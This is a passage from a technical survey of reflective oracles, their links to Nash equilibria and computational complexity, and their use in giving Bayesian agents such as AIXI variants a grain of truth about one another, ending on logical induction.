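- For the first player, heads scores y on average and tails scores 1 − y. The first player's version of E therefore returns 1 with probability y, so this player picks heads if y is above 1/2 and tails if it is below.
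- The second player wants the picks to differ. This player's version of E returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so the second player picks heads if x is below 1/2 and tails if it is above.

If y were above 1/2, x would be 1, and then y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0, and then y would be 1. So y is 1/2, and by the same reasoning x is too. This is the Nash equilibrium of classical game theory, but neither player is programmed to randomize. The randomness comes from O, which can answer at random because both actions are equally good.

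Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players with two actions each, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if O satisfies the two conditions for the players' queries. This holds because Nash equilibrium and the two conditions both amount to the rule that a player never takes an action with a lower expected score than the alternative.

So every reflective oracle gives a Nash equilibrium of every such game with rational payoffs. Conversely, for each equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The construction fixes the equilibrium probabilities as O's answers to the players' queries, and the general existence theorem guarantees that the remaining answers can be filled in. Many oracles produce the same equilibrium, because an oracle also determines the outcomes of many other games. In *Probabilistic Oracle Machines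 and Nash Equilibria*, an announcement of the paper, jessicata (2015) credits this kind of oracle to a suggestion by Christiano.

Here the other players are programs inside W, and the agent treats them like any other part of the world, whereas a textbook description of a game lists its players separately. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore present the result as a foundation for game theory that doesn't treat players as special.

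### The same agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 stands for cooperating, and the payoffs are divided by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Cooperating scores 1/3 less than defecting whatever the opponent does. E therefore returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, O answers 0, and the agent defects.

Two agents with identical code defect and receive 1 each, even though each can predict the other perfectly, whereas two FairBots cooperate and receive 2 each. The agents defect because W(a) changes one player's action and holds the other's fixed, while FairBot's action depends on what its opponent does. The reflective-oracle model reproduces classical game theory, including the result that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

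The oracle itself is compatible with cooperation. *Reflective Oracles and Superationality*, an online post, asks whether agents with reflective oracles can do better than Nash equilibrium. They can with a different program, which draws a threshold at random, asks O whether its opponent cooperates with a probability above that threshold, and cooperates if O answers 1. Apart from rounding in the threshold, this program cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, so two copies can have any shared probability of cooperating, from 0 to 1.

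If each copy cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, as ε-grounded FairBot does, their common probability x of cooperating must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x. The only solution is x = 1, so they always cooperate. The program finishes after one query, without the chain of simulations that ε-grounded FairBot needs, but it relies on an oracle that nobody can build in full.

### Turning a finite oracle into a game

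An agent in a particular game needs answers to only a few queries. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to compute them for a set of n queries that meets two requirements:

- The set is closed, meaning that programs in its queries ask O only about queries in the set.
- The set is bounded, meaning that each program calls O at most B times.

They turn such a set into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with actions 0 and 1. In any Nash equilibrium, the first n players' probabilities of choosing 1 are valid answer probabilities for O.

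| Type of player | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main | n | Each plays 1 with the probability that O answers 1 to one query |
| Copy | nB | Each matches the probability of one main player |
| Auxiliary | nB | Each keeps one copy player's probability in line |

A main player represents a query about a program M with threshold p. Action 0 gives the player utility p, and action 1 gives it an expected utility equal to the probability that M returns 1. In equilibrium, the player therefore chooses 1 if this probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, as the two conditions require.

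M's probability depends on O's answers, and M might send the same query several times and get different answers. The copy players supply these independent answers. Suppose a main player chooses 1 with probability q and its copy chooses 1 with probability r. The copy scores 1 if it matches its auxiliary player, which scores 1 in two cases:

- It plays 0, the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0. This has probability r(1 − q), given that the auxiliary player plays 0.
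- It plays 1, the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. This has probability (1 − r)q, given that the auxiliary player plays 1.

The difference between these probabilities is r − q. If r were larger than q, the auxiliary player would always play 0, and the copy would play 0 to match it, making r zero. If r were smaller than q, both would play 1 by the same reasoning, making r one. Both cases contradict their assumptions, so r equals q in every equilibrium.

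For the self-contradicting program, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. Action 0 gives the main player a payoff of 1/2. Action 1 gives a payoff of 1 if the copy plays 0, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the main player chooses each action with probability 1/2, which is the answer found above. With ten queries and up to three calls each, the game would have 70 players.

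With this construction, any method for finding Nash equilibria also computes the oracle's answers. One slow method goes through every combination of players playing 0, playing 1 or randomizing, and solves the resulting polynomial equations. With 70 players, there are 3^70 combinations, or about 2.5 × 10^33.

The oracle's exact answer probabilities may be irrational. Suppose a program asks O twice whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and returns 0 only if both answers are 1. If O answers 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x², and the only consistent value of x is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Equilibria of games can also be irrational. According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), John Nash described a simple three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

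A computer can approximate such numbers instead. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, players use only actions whose payoff is within ε of the best. If O's answers come from such an equilibrium of the game above, they can be wrong only when M's probability is within a small margin of the threshold, and for a fixed set of queries this margin shrinks to zero with ε. An agent that relies on these answers might choose the worse action, but only when the two actions are almost equally good. The near-optimal version of AIXI also allows slightly suboptimal choices.

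### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Computing an equilibrium is possible in principle but probably slow for large games. The problem belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a huge network of one-way paths, described by a short program that gives the points before and after any given point. The task is to start from one end of a path and find another endpoint. One must exist, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a faster method than following it that works for every network.

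A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest problems in the class PPAD. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, extended the result to three players, and researchers then proved it for two.

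Finding exact equilibria with three or more players seems to be harder still. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020) places this problem in the class FIXP, which lies between what computers can solve in polynomial time and what they can solve with polynomial memory. Approximation doesn't fully avoid the difficulty, because an approximate equilibrium may be far from an exact one. Finding a point close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) puts the best known bound on that comparison well above polynomial time.

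The problem remains hard even when large errors are allowed if there are many players, each with only two actions, as in the game built from O's queries. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) considers games in which each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games against at most three others. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies from which no player can gain more than δ by deviating, for any fixed δ below 1/12.

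Hardness results are stronger for well-supported equilibria. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) introduced a technique for proving hardness with large errors. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), researchers used this technique to prove hardness for every fixed ε below 1, even when all payoffs are 0 or 1. At ε = 1, any strategies would qualify.

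The difficulty carries over to reflective oracles, because one can write any of these games as a set of agents that each make one query. A fast general method for finding O's answers would therefore also find equilibria fast.

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems are slow to solve. They would have fast solutions if P equaled NP, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described whether P equals NP as an open question on December 3. These results also concern the hardest games of a given size. An ordinary computer can solve Matching Pennies and many other small games immediately.

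### Oracles with a time limit

The finite construction needs a list of queries fixed in advance. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online post, instead tries to define an oracle for all programs that run within a time limit.

The obvious definition gives each query a number n and requires O to be right about every program that finishes within, say, n² steps. This fails because a program can give a larger number to the next program it asks about. Let A be any program that eventually halts, however long it takes. Define a helper program that receives n and does the following:

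1. Run A for n steps. If A halts, return its output.
2. Otherwise, ask O what the helper program returns when it receives 2^n, and return the answer.

Writing 2^n takes only n + 1 binary digits, so the helper stays within its time limit. The limit rises from n to 2^n with each program in the chain. Starting from n = 10, the second program runs A for 1,024 steps and the third for about 10^308. Because O must be correct about every program in the chain, it must be correct about A's output. No computable oracle could be correct about every A that halts, because some A could compute O's answer about A and return the opposite.

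The repair is to forbid the number from increasing. A program with number n may query O only about programs with numbers up to n. The same rule applies to those programs, so n limits every program in the chain. O may answer arbitrarily about programs that break the rule. A later post, *Bounded Oracle Induction*, simplifies the definition by using a single time limit for a program and all the programs it queries O about.

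For any given limit on query length, there are only finitely many queries, so the oracle is computable. But a limit of 100 binary digits still allows about 2.5 × 10^30 queries, and the corresponding game has even more players.

*Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* makes two claims about what a program can do with such an oracle. Both may require the oracle's time limit to be a constant multiple of the original limit.

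The first claim is that the program can solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve within the same memory limit, even if the ordinary program takes exponentially longer. In the proof, one program carries out a few steps of the calculation, writes the contents of its memory into a query, and asks O what a second program would return if it continued from there. The second program does the same, and so on until the calculation is finished. With 1,000 bits of memory, the full calculation could take about 10^301 steps, but each program only has to carry out a few steps and write out about 1,000 bits.

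The second claim is that one query can replace a search through exponentially many possibilities. For a logical formula with 20 true-or-false variables, a program can set the variables at random and return 1 if the formula is true. If any setting makes it true, the program returns 1 with probability at least 1/2^20. Asking O whether the probability is above 1/2^21 therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution. *Bounded Oracle Induction* uses this method. Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is NP-complete, so an oracle of this kind that ran in polynomial time would mean that P equals NP.

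*Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* describes its results as very preliminary and worked out in about two hours. One commenter found the proof of the first claim unclear. They also thought the proof that such oracles exist was not rigorous, though they expected it to work. Because both claims give only lower bounds on the oracle's power, they wanted an upper bound as well. Another reader asked for formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

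The relay argument seems sound for calculations that end. The last program returns its result with certainty, so O has to report it correctly. This determines what the previous program returns, and so on back to the first.

The existence proof also seems repairable. One potential problem is that whether a program meets its time limit could depend on O's answers, which aren't yet defined. We can avoid this by counting a program as within the limit only if it would meet it whatever answers it received and it queries O only about other such programs. These programs then form a set that doesn't depend on O, and the general theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues provides an oracle for any set of queries. The set is also finite, closed and bounded, so the game construction applies to it.

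### One oracle for everyone

All of these results assume that the agents use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each chooses left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. There are three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or each chooses at random with equal odds. One reflective oracle makes both drivers choose left, and another makes both choose right. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they choose different sides and score 0, because each oracle is guaranteed to be right only about programs that use it.

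*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes a reflective oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that agents using the same oracle can still have different priors, or initial beliefs about the world.

If programs compute the oracle's answers themselves, sharing an oracle means sharing a method for picking an equilibrium. Two authors whose programs use different methods could fail to coordinate, like the two drivers. FairBot's authors don't need to agree on a method. The programs also need private sources of randomness, because a player in Matching Pennies who could read the opponent's coin flips in advance would always win.

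### Selecting an equilibrium

A shared oracle might still select a bad equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both score 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. If O makes both choose B, neither can gain by changing alone, so O satisfies its conditions while both players score 0. Game theorists exclude this outcome by assuming each player has a tiny chance of acting at random, which makes A slightly better than B. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop where participants looked for reflective-oracle counterparts of this refinement of Nash equilibrium and others.

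Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* proposes choosing a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make some players better off without making any worse off. If two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma each copy the other's probability of cooperating, this choice would lead both to cooperate with certainty. Two causal decision theorists would still defect, because mutual defection is their only equilibrium.

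The rule also has to specify whose interests count. If it counted a spectator who wants both players to do badly, every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma would be Pareto optimal, because any change that helped both players would hurt the spectator.

Any selection rule will sometimes have to jump. For example, a program could return O's answer about itself with probability 1/3 and otherwise flip a coin that gives 1 with probability t. O is asked whether the program returns 1 with probability above 1/2. When t is below 1/4, O must answer 0, and when t is above 3/4, it must answer 1. In between, both answers are consistent, as is one random mixture of them. But the mixture's probability of 1 falls as t rises, so the rule can't use it to move gradually from 0 to 1. Wherever the rule switches, a tiny change in t causes a large change in O's answer.

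*A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* notes that such jumps make it harder to analyze how an agent's policy affects the oracle. It relates the jumps to the fact that a mixture of two reflective oracles need not be reflective. The post therefore constructs a counterpart of reflective oracles from correlated equilibria, since any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. With a shared random signal, the two drivers could both keep left half the time and both keep right the other half, without ever crashing. They can't do this if O answers each of them independently.

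## Learning agents that can model one another

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents each make a single choice and start with a program that describes their world, including the other players. In a longer game, players usually have to learn how their opponents behave. A Bayesian player starts with a prior that assigns a probability to each strategy an opponent might use, and updates it after every move. But the opponents are learning in the same way, so the prior has to include strategies as sophisticated as the player's own.

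### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting a sequence. It treats every program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the true source is a computable probability distribution with initial weight w, the mixture of all hypotheses gives any data at least w times the probability that the true distribution gives them. This property, called dominance, makes the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter cite the result that if a predictor that uses the true distribution makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus roughly a multiple of √E.

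AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this method to agents that act. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, for instance 0.9 times as much with each round, which keeps the total finite. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that AIXI follows the policy with the highest average total reward across all environments, weighted by their probabilities. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

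AIXI can learn about any computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. Then there is a computable environment that runs this program and pays 0 for as long as the agent does what the program does. If the agent ever deviates, the environment pays 1 in every round from then on.
2. This environment has some weight w in AIXI's prior. Everything AIXI sees there fits it perfectly, so its weight never falls below w.
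3. AIXI follows its own policy, so it always receives 0. As it learns this, the reward it expects from continuing falls towards 0.
4. Deviating always has an expected value of at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from continuing, it deviates from its own policy, which is impossible.

AIXI is not computable, and neither is a world in which an agent sees another AIXI's moves, because a program for that world would also compute those moves. AIXI's prior includes some environments that are only lower semicomputable, but any environment in the prior that is certain to produce an observation in every round is computable. Two AIXIs that play each other are therefore outside each other's priors, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

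### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat one game forever, each playing a best response to its beliefs. They showed that the players learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. For every ε above zero, play then approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

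The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which every player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. A player whose prior covers the class plays a best response to that prior, and this response must also belong to the class, or the opponents' priors will give it zero probability. The class of all strategies doesn't work because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

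Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that contains a best response to any prior over the class. For each round t, the class includes a "grim trigger" strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It also includes the version that never defects first. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and the class includes a grim trigger strategy for each choice.

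Suppose the payoffs are the ones used here, the discount factor is 0.9, and a player believes that the opponent will start defecting next round with probability q, and otherwise never. Defecting now is worth 3 this round and 9 in later ones, or 12 in total. Continuing to cooperate is worth 20 − 9.9q, so the player keeps cooperating as long as q is below about 0.81. Two such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

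Adding tit for tat to the class breaks the property. A player who expects a grim trigger opponent to defect soon might defect first, then return to cooperation in case the opponent is playing tit for tat. Grim trigger strategies never return to cooperation, and tit for tat never defects first, so this best response is outside the class.

John Nachbar proved that many larger classes fail too. His result covers repeated games such as Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and players do worse if their opponents can predict them. In such games, no class can satisfy all four of these conditions:

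- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. If one adds small random real numbers to the payoffs of Matching Pennies, a player's two actions almost never have exactly equal expected value, so rational players have no reason to randomize. But if both play deterministically, either they fail to predict each other or one of them misses a chance to exploit the other.

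### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving all players the same reflective oracle O. Their class contains every strategy that a program with coin flips and access to O can compute, including all computable strategies. They show that the class contains its own best responses by handling programs that never answer, then the prior, and finally ties between actions.

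One can list all programs, but no computable procedure can remove those that sometimes run forever without choosing an action. The oracle O instead assigns their missing probability to actions. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. When asked whether the program returns 1 with probability above p, O answers yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.8. Its answers switch from yes to no somewhere between those values. If they switch at 0.6, the program counts as returning 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. A binary search over p finds the switching point without running the program, so every program in the list defines a proper strategy.

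The prior is a weighted mixture of all these strategies. If the weights add up to 1 (for example, one half for the first program, a quarter for the second and so on), a program with access to O can compute the mixture to any precision, so the mixture is itself a strategy in the class. Priors that favor simple programs are harder to handle, because their weights are only lower semicomputable and may add up to less than 1. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write a program that obtains its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem and uses its own completed probabilities to rescale the mixture. The rescaled mixture is in the class and dominates every strategy in it.

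The best response must also be in the class, and it is, because a program with access to O can carry it out. The program can estimate the expected reward of each action to any desired precision, since discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. It can't tell whether two actions are exactly tied, but as in one-shot games, a query to O picks the better action, or either one if they are tied.

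This result doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class violates the theorem's condition on deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that in round t uses O to find what the t-th program in the list would do, and does the opposite. If the t-th program is deterministic, this strategy gives that program's action probability 0 in round t. So no deterministic strategy in the class can always take actions to which Wyeth and colleagues' strategy gives positive probability.

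Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either. Arbitrary real numbers can't be added to the payoffs of players in this class, because there are only countably many programs. The way O completes programs that run forever also affects the value of each action, so O can make two actions exactly equal in value.

### Convergence when the players know the game

Leike and colleagues prove that every computable game, with any number of players, has strategies in the class that are all best responses to each other. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player would also act optimally after moves that never happen in actual play. But the result assumes that the players already know each other's strategies.

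Wyeth and colleagues prove the result for players who have to learn. If all players know the payoffs of a repeated game, observe each other's actions, and play best responses to the mixture over the class, they eventually play almost as in some ε-Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies with strong discounting, the players eventually choose heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. As in the one-shot game, the randomness comes from O.

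The 2016 paper had already stated that this follows from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The later paper, which has two of the same authors, corrects and extends it in several ways:

- It constructs the class of strategies explicitly and proves that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which the earlier paper had not fully done.
- It drops the claim that each player has to know that the others are Bayesian.
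- It allows any finite number of actions and observations, with separate types for each, whereas the earlier proofs encoded everything in binary.
- It requires the prior's weights to add up to 1 when players choose hypotheses at random, as they do in unknown games. If the weights added up to 0.9, one draw in ten would initially return no hypothesis at all.

Learning agents that converge to an equilibrium may not converge to a good one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might not end up cooperating, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

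### Why unknown games need exploration

If players don't know the rules of the game, a grain of truth is not enough to make them play well. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies, which the first player wins if the picks match and the second wins if they differ. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always picks heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. The first could win every time by always picking heads, and the second could win more often by picking tails.

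Neither player departs from the current pattern, because each has a "dogmatic" prior, which gives high probability to worlds where any departure leads to zero reward forever. Each player wins sometimes, so changing seems too risky. Both priors give the true world positive probability, but the players never take the actions that would reveal it.

Thompson sampling explores more. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true until only a small part of the discounted future remains, then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, 99% of the discounted weight lies in the first 44 rounds. A dogmatic agent that gave 1% probability to worlds where tails was better would pick tails for a long stretch about once in a hundred draws. If this did no harm, the hypothesis that picking tails led to disaster would lose probability.

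Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if all players use Thompson sampling over their class, the probability that each plays an ε-best response converges to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents. The resulting equilibrium is weaker than a subgame perfect one, since players don't learn how others would react to moves that nobody makes.

Exploration is also dangerous if some actions really are disastrous. The theorem compares the agent's expected reward with the best reward still possible after what has already happened. An agent that enters a permanent trap while exploring therefore counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better. The cautious Bayesian player avoids such traps, but may also avoid harmless actions forever.

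### Building the oracle in the limit

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues construct one that is limit-computable:

1. List all possible queries. At stage k, consider only the first k of them, and write each answer probability as a multiple of 1/2^k.
2. Run the program in each of these queries for k steps, using the current answers and treating them as slightly uncertain. Reject any set of answers that already violates the conditions for a reflective oracle.
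3. If a set survives, extend it to stage k + 1. This adds one query and may change each earlier answer by at most 1/2^(k+1).
4. If no extension survives, go back to an earlier stage and try another set.

A reflective oracle exists, and at every stage, rounding its answers gives a set that the search never rules out, so the search can always continue. Each stage has only finitely many sets to try, so the search returns to it only finitely many times. Every answer therefore eventually stops changing, and the final answers form a reflective oracle.

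For example, a program can ask O whether it will itself return 1 with probability above one half, then do the opposite. If the search first sets O's answer to 1, no conflict appears while k is smaller than the number of steps the program needs. Once the program finishes within k steps, it returns 0 almost always, so the answer should have been 0. The search has to backtrack and eventually settles near one half. If the program started with a trillion steps of irrelevant calculation, the wrong answer could remain for a trillion stages.

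The search is slow even before such surprises, because at stage 10 ten queries with 1,025 possible answers each give about 10^30 combinations.

The existence of a limit-computable reflective oracle also implies that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem. If a program could use O to decide which programs halt, it could also compute O's answer about that program in finite time and then do the opposite. But not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle can complete, in any way, programs that run forever, including in ways that no computer could approximate.

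### Limit-computable agents and AIXI

With this oracle, the best responses and the Thompson sampling strategies are also limit-computable. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, is not limit-computable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described it as "only limit-computable".

Besides ties between actions, AIXI has a problem with environments that may end. The original definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while another gives a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever without further reward. AIXI chooses the second action. The limit-computable, near-optimal version of AIXI avoids this by also counting rewards received before the world ends.

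Agents that use a reflective oracle avoid both problems without accepting a suboptimal action, because the oracle may choose randomly between tied actions and completes every environment so that none ends. In this respect, an agent whose prior includes agents as powerful as itself is easier to approximate than AIXI, whose prior doesn't.

### No guarantee at any finite time

A computer still cannot follow a limit-computable strategy. To act in round 1, an agent needs the final answers to its queries, but at every finite stage of the search it has only guesses. A guess at stage k is within 1/2^k of the final answer if it is on the branch that the search finally settles on. No computable rule can tell the agent how many stages to run before its guess is on that branch. With such a rule, a program could calculate O's answer about itself closely enough to do the opposite.

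An agent that stops the search early therefore uses different answers from those in the theorems. If two agents stop at different stages, they may also use different oracles, like the two drivers who fail to coordinate on which side of the road to drive on.

Even with the exact oracle, the convergence theorems don't give a rate of convergence. Dominance limits the total prediction error. If the opponent's strategy has weight 1/1,000, a player who predicts with the mixture will on average be at most about 10 bits more surprised over the whole game than one who knows the strategy. But this extra surprise can come at any time. An opponent might play tit for tat for a billion rounds and then start defecting, so a long run of accurate predictions doesn't guarantee that the next one will be right.

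### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its environment but plans its own future actions by searching through everything it could do. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI that predicts its own future actions too. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't need to search through long plans.

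This creates a grain of truth problem with only one agent. Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself only if its prior includes its own policy, which in turn depends on the prior. Catt and colleagues assumed that the prior meets this condition but gave no example where it does. Wyeth and colleagues give one, using the class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle.

The 2023 paper's other assumption, that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", is harder to justify. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that it almost assumes the conclusion, and illustrates the problem with an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to move to another island and is an excellent swimmer. After jumping into the water, it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

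Suppose staying is worth 5, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. An agent that gives itself a 40% chance of swimming after it jumps expects 4 from jumping, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned its whole route would jump, because it would treat swimming as its own choice.

An agent can also benefit from distrusting its future actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms makes it malfunction. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, planning each time to behave properly. Wyeth's "self-reflective AIXI" predicts its actions and observations as one sequence, so it can learn that it misbehaves there. It chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones instead of assuming that it will control them.

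Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent's expected reward is close to the best possible if the environment is deterministic and the agent is almost certain of how the environment works and of its own decision rule. Wyeth later added a note that the theorem is "currently broken". One step in the proof assumes that the agent correctly values actions it won't take, but the agent can underestimate them. Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

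The sink-or-swim problem seems to show how an agent's trust in itself can fail. Suppose the agent is 99.9% certain that it understands the water correctly and that its decision rule makes it stay. It gives the remaining 0.1% to a hypothesis in which it jumps and swimming is worse than sinking. Jumping would refute the main hypothesis, so the agent would then believe the other one and sink. It is therefore right to predict that it will stay, and right not to trust itself in the water.

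There can be another consistent solution in which the agent expects to jump and swim, and does so. Wyeth suggests that the theorem might be repaired by using cooperative oracles, which Garrabrant proposed for selecting good outcomes when several are consistent.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair Self-AIXI by making it explore with a small probability of taking a random action. It then sometimes jumps, so it can learn what it does in the water. They prove that its expected reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible, given only a grain of truth. This kind of guarantee requires some randomness, since Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve it for every small ε.

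Kim and Lee use the same method for a new agent, AIQI, which predicts its total future reward without a model of the world. They prove that several AIQI agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium when they play each other. Because AIQI's future reward depends on its own policy, it also needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle again provides.

The proof illustrates how far such guarantees are from practice. The agent must accurately predict what would happen if it departed from its policy for many steps in a row, and random exploration very rarely produces such a run. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε of 0.1, the proof's formulas allow random exploration in at most one step in a thousand. The error in the agent's predictions must then fall below 10^−120 before the guarantee applies. The agent may do well much earlier, but the proof doesn't show when.

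### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, extends self-prediction to a theory of many agents. Its hypotheses are "universes", programs that produce both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The predictor, a reflective universal inductor, starts from a prior that favors short programs and includes all computable universes. It computes joint probabilities for the next action and observation from the history. A reflective oracle widens the class to universes that contain other agents of the same kind, which provides the grain of truth.

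An agent that predicts its own actions together with everything else can treat its choice as evidence about what other agents will do. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can produce both agents. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore gives more weight to universes where other agents resemble this one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

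An agent can rationally cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it believes its opponent is likely enough to make the same choice as it does. If it assigns this probability s, then with the payoffs used here it expects 2s from cooperating and 3 − 2s from defecting, so it cooperates when s is above 3/4. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect even against exact copies. FairBot also cooperates, but it needs its opponent's code, whereas this agent can learn from experience how similar its opponent is.

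Cooperation still depends on what the agents believe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Two agents that always defect may never see evidence that if one had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too. The convergence theorem assumes a grain of truth. In the universal version, a reflective oracle provides it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on a computer that runs for a finite time either.

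## Logical induction and trust in one's future beliefs

Probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence at once. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A reasoner who obeys the law must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit.

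The traditional argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. When the bets are about mathematics, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that a reasoner doesn't can arrange a Dutch book against that reasoner. Philosophers such as Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells therefore called for a weaker standard. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one that only requires a reasoner to withstand betting strategies that a program can work out in polynomial time. A logical inductor is a computable process that meets this standard.

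### Prices, traders and exploitation

The inductor's probabilities are prices in an imaginary stock market, where a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The model has three parts:

- A deductive process adds a finite number of proved sentences each day. For example, the sentences proved by day n could be all those with a proof in S of at most n characters.
- On each day n, the inductor sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. It must buy and sell any number of shares at these prices.
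- A trader is a program that writes a trading rule for each day. The rule determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. The program must write the rule for day n in time polynomial in n.

Shares in an unsettled sentence have no definite value yet, so a trader's net worth is calculated separately in each world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence proved by that day true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

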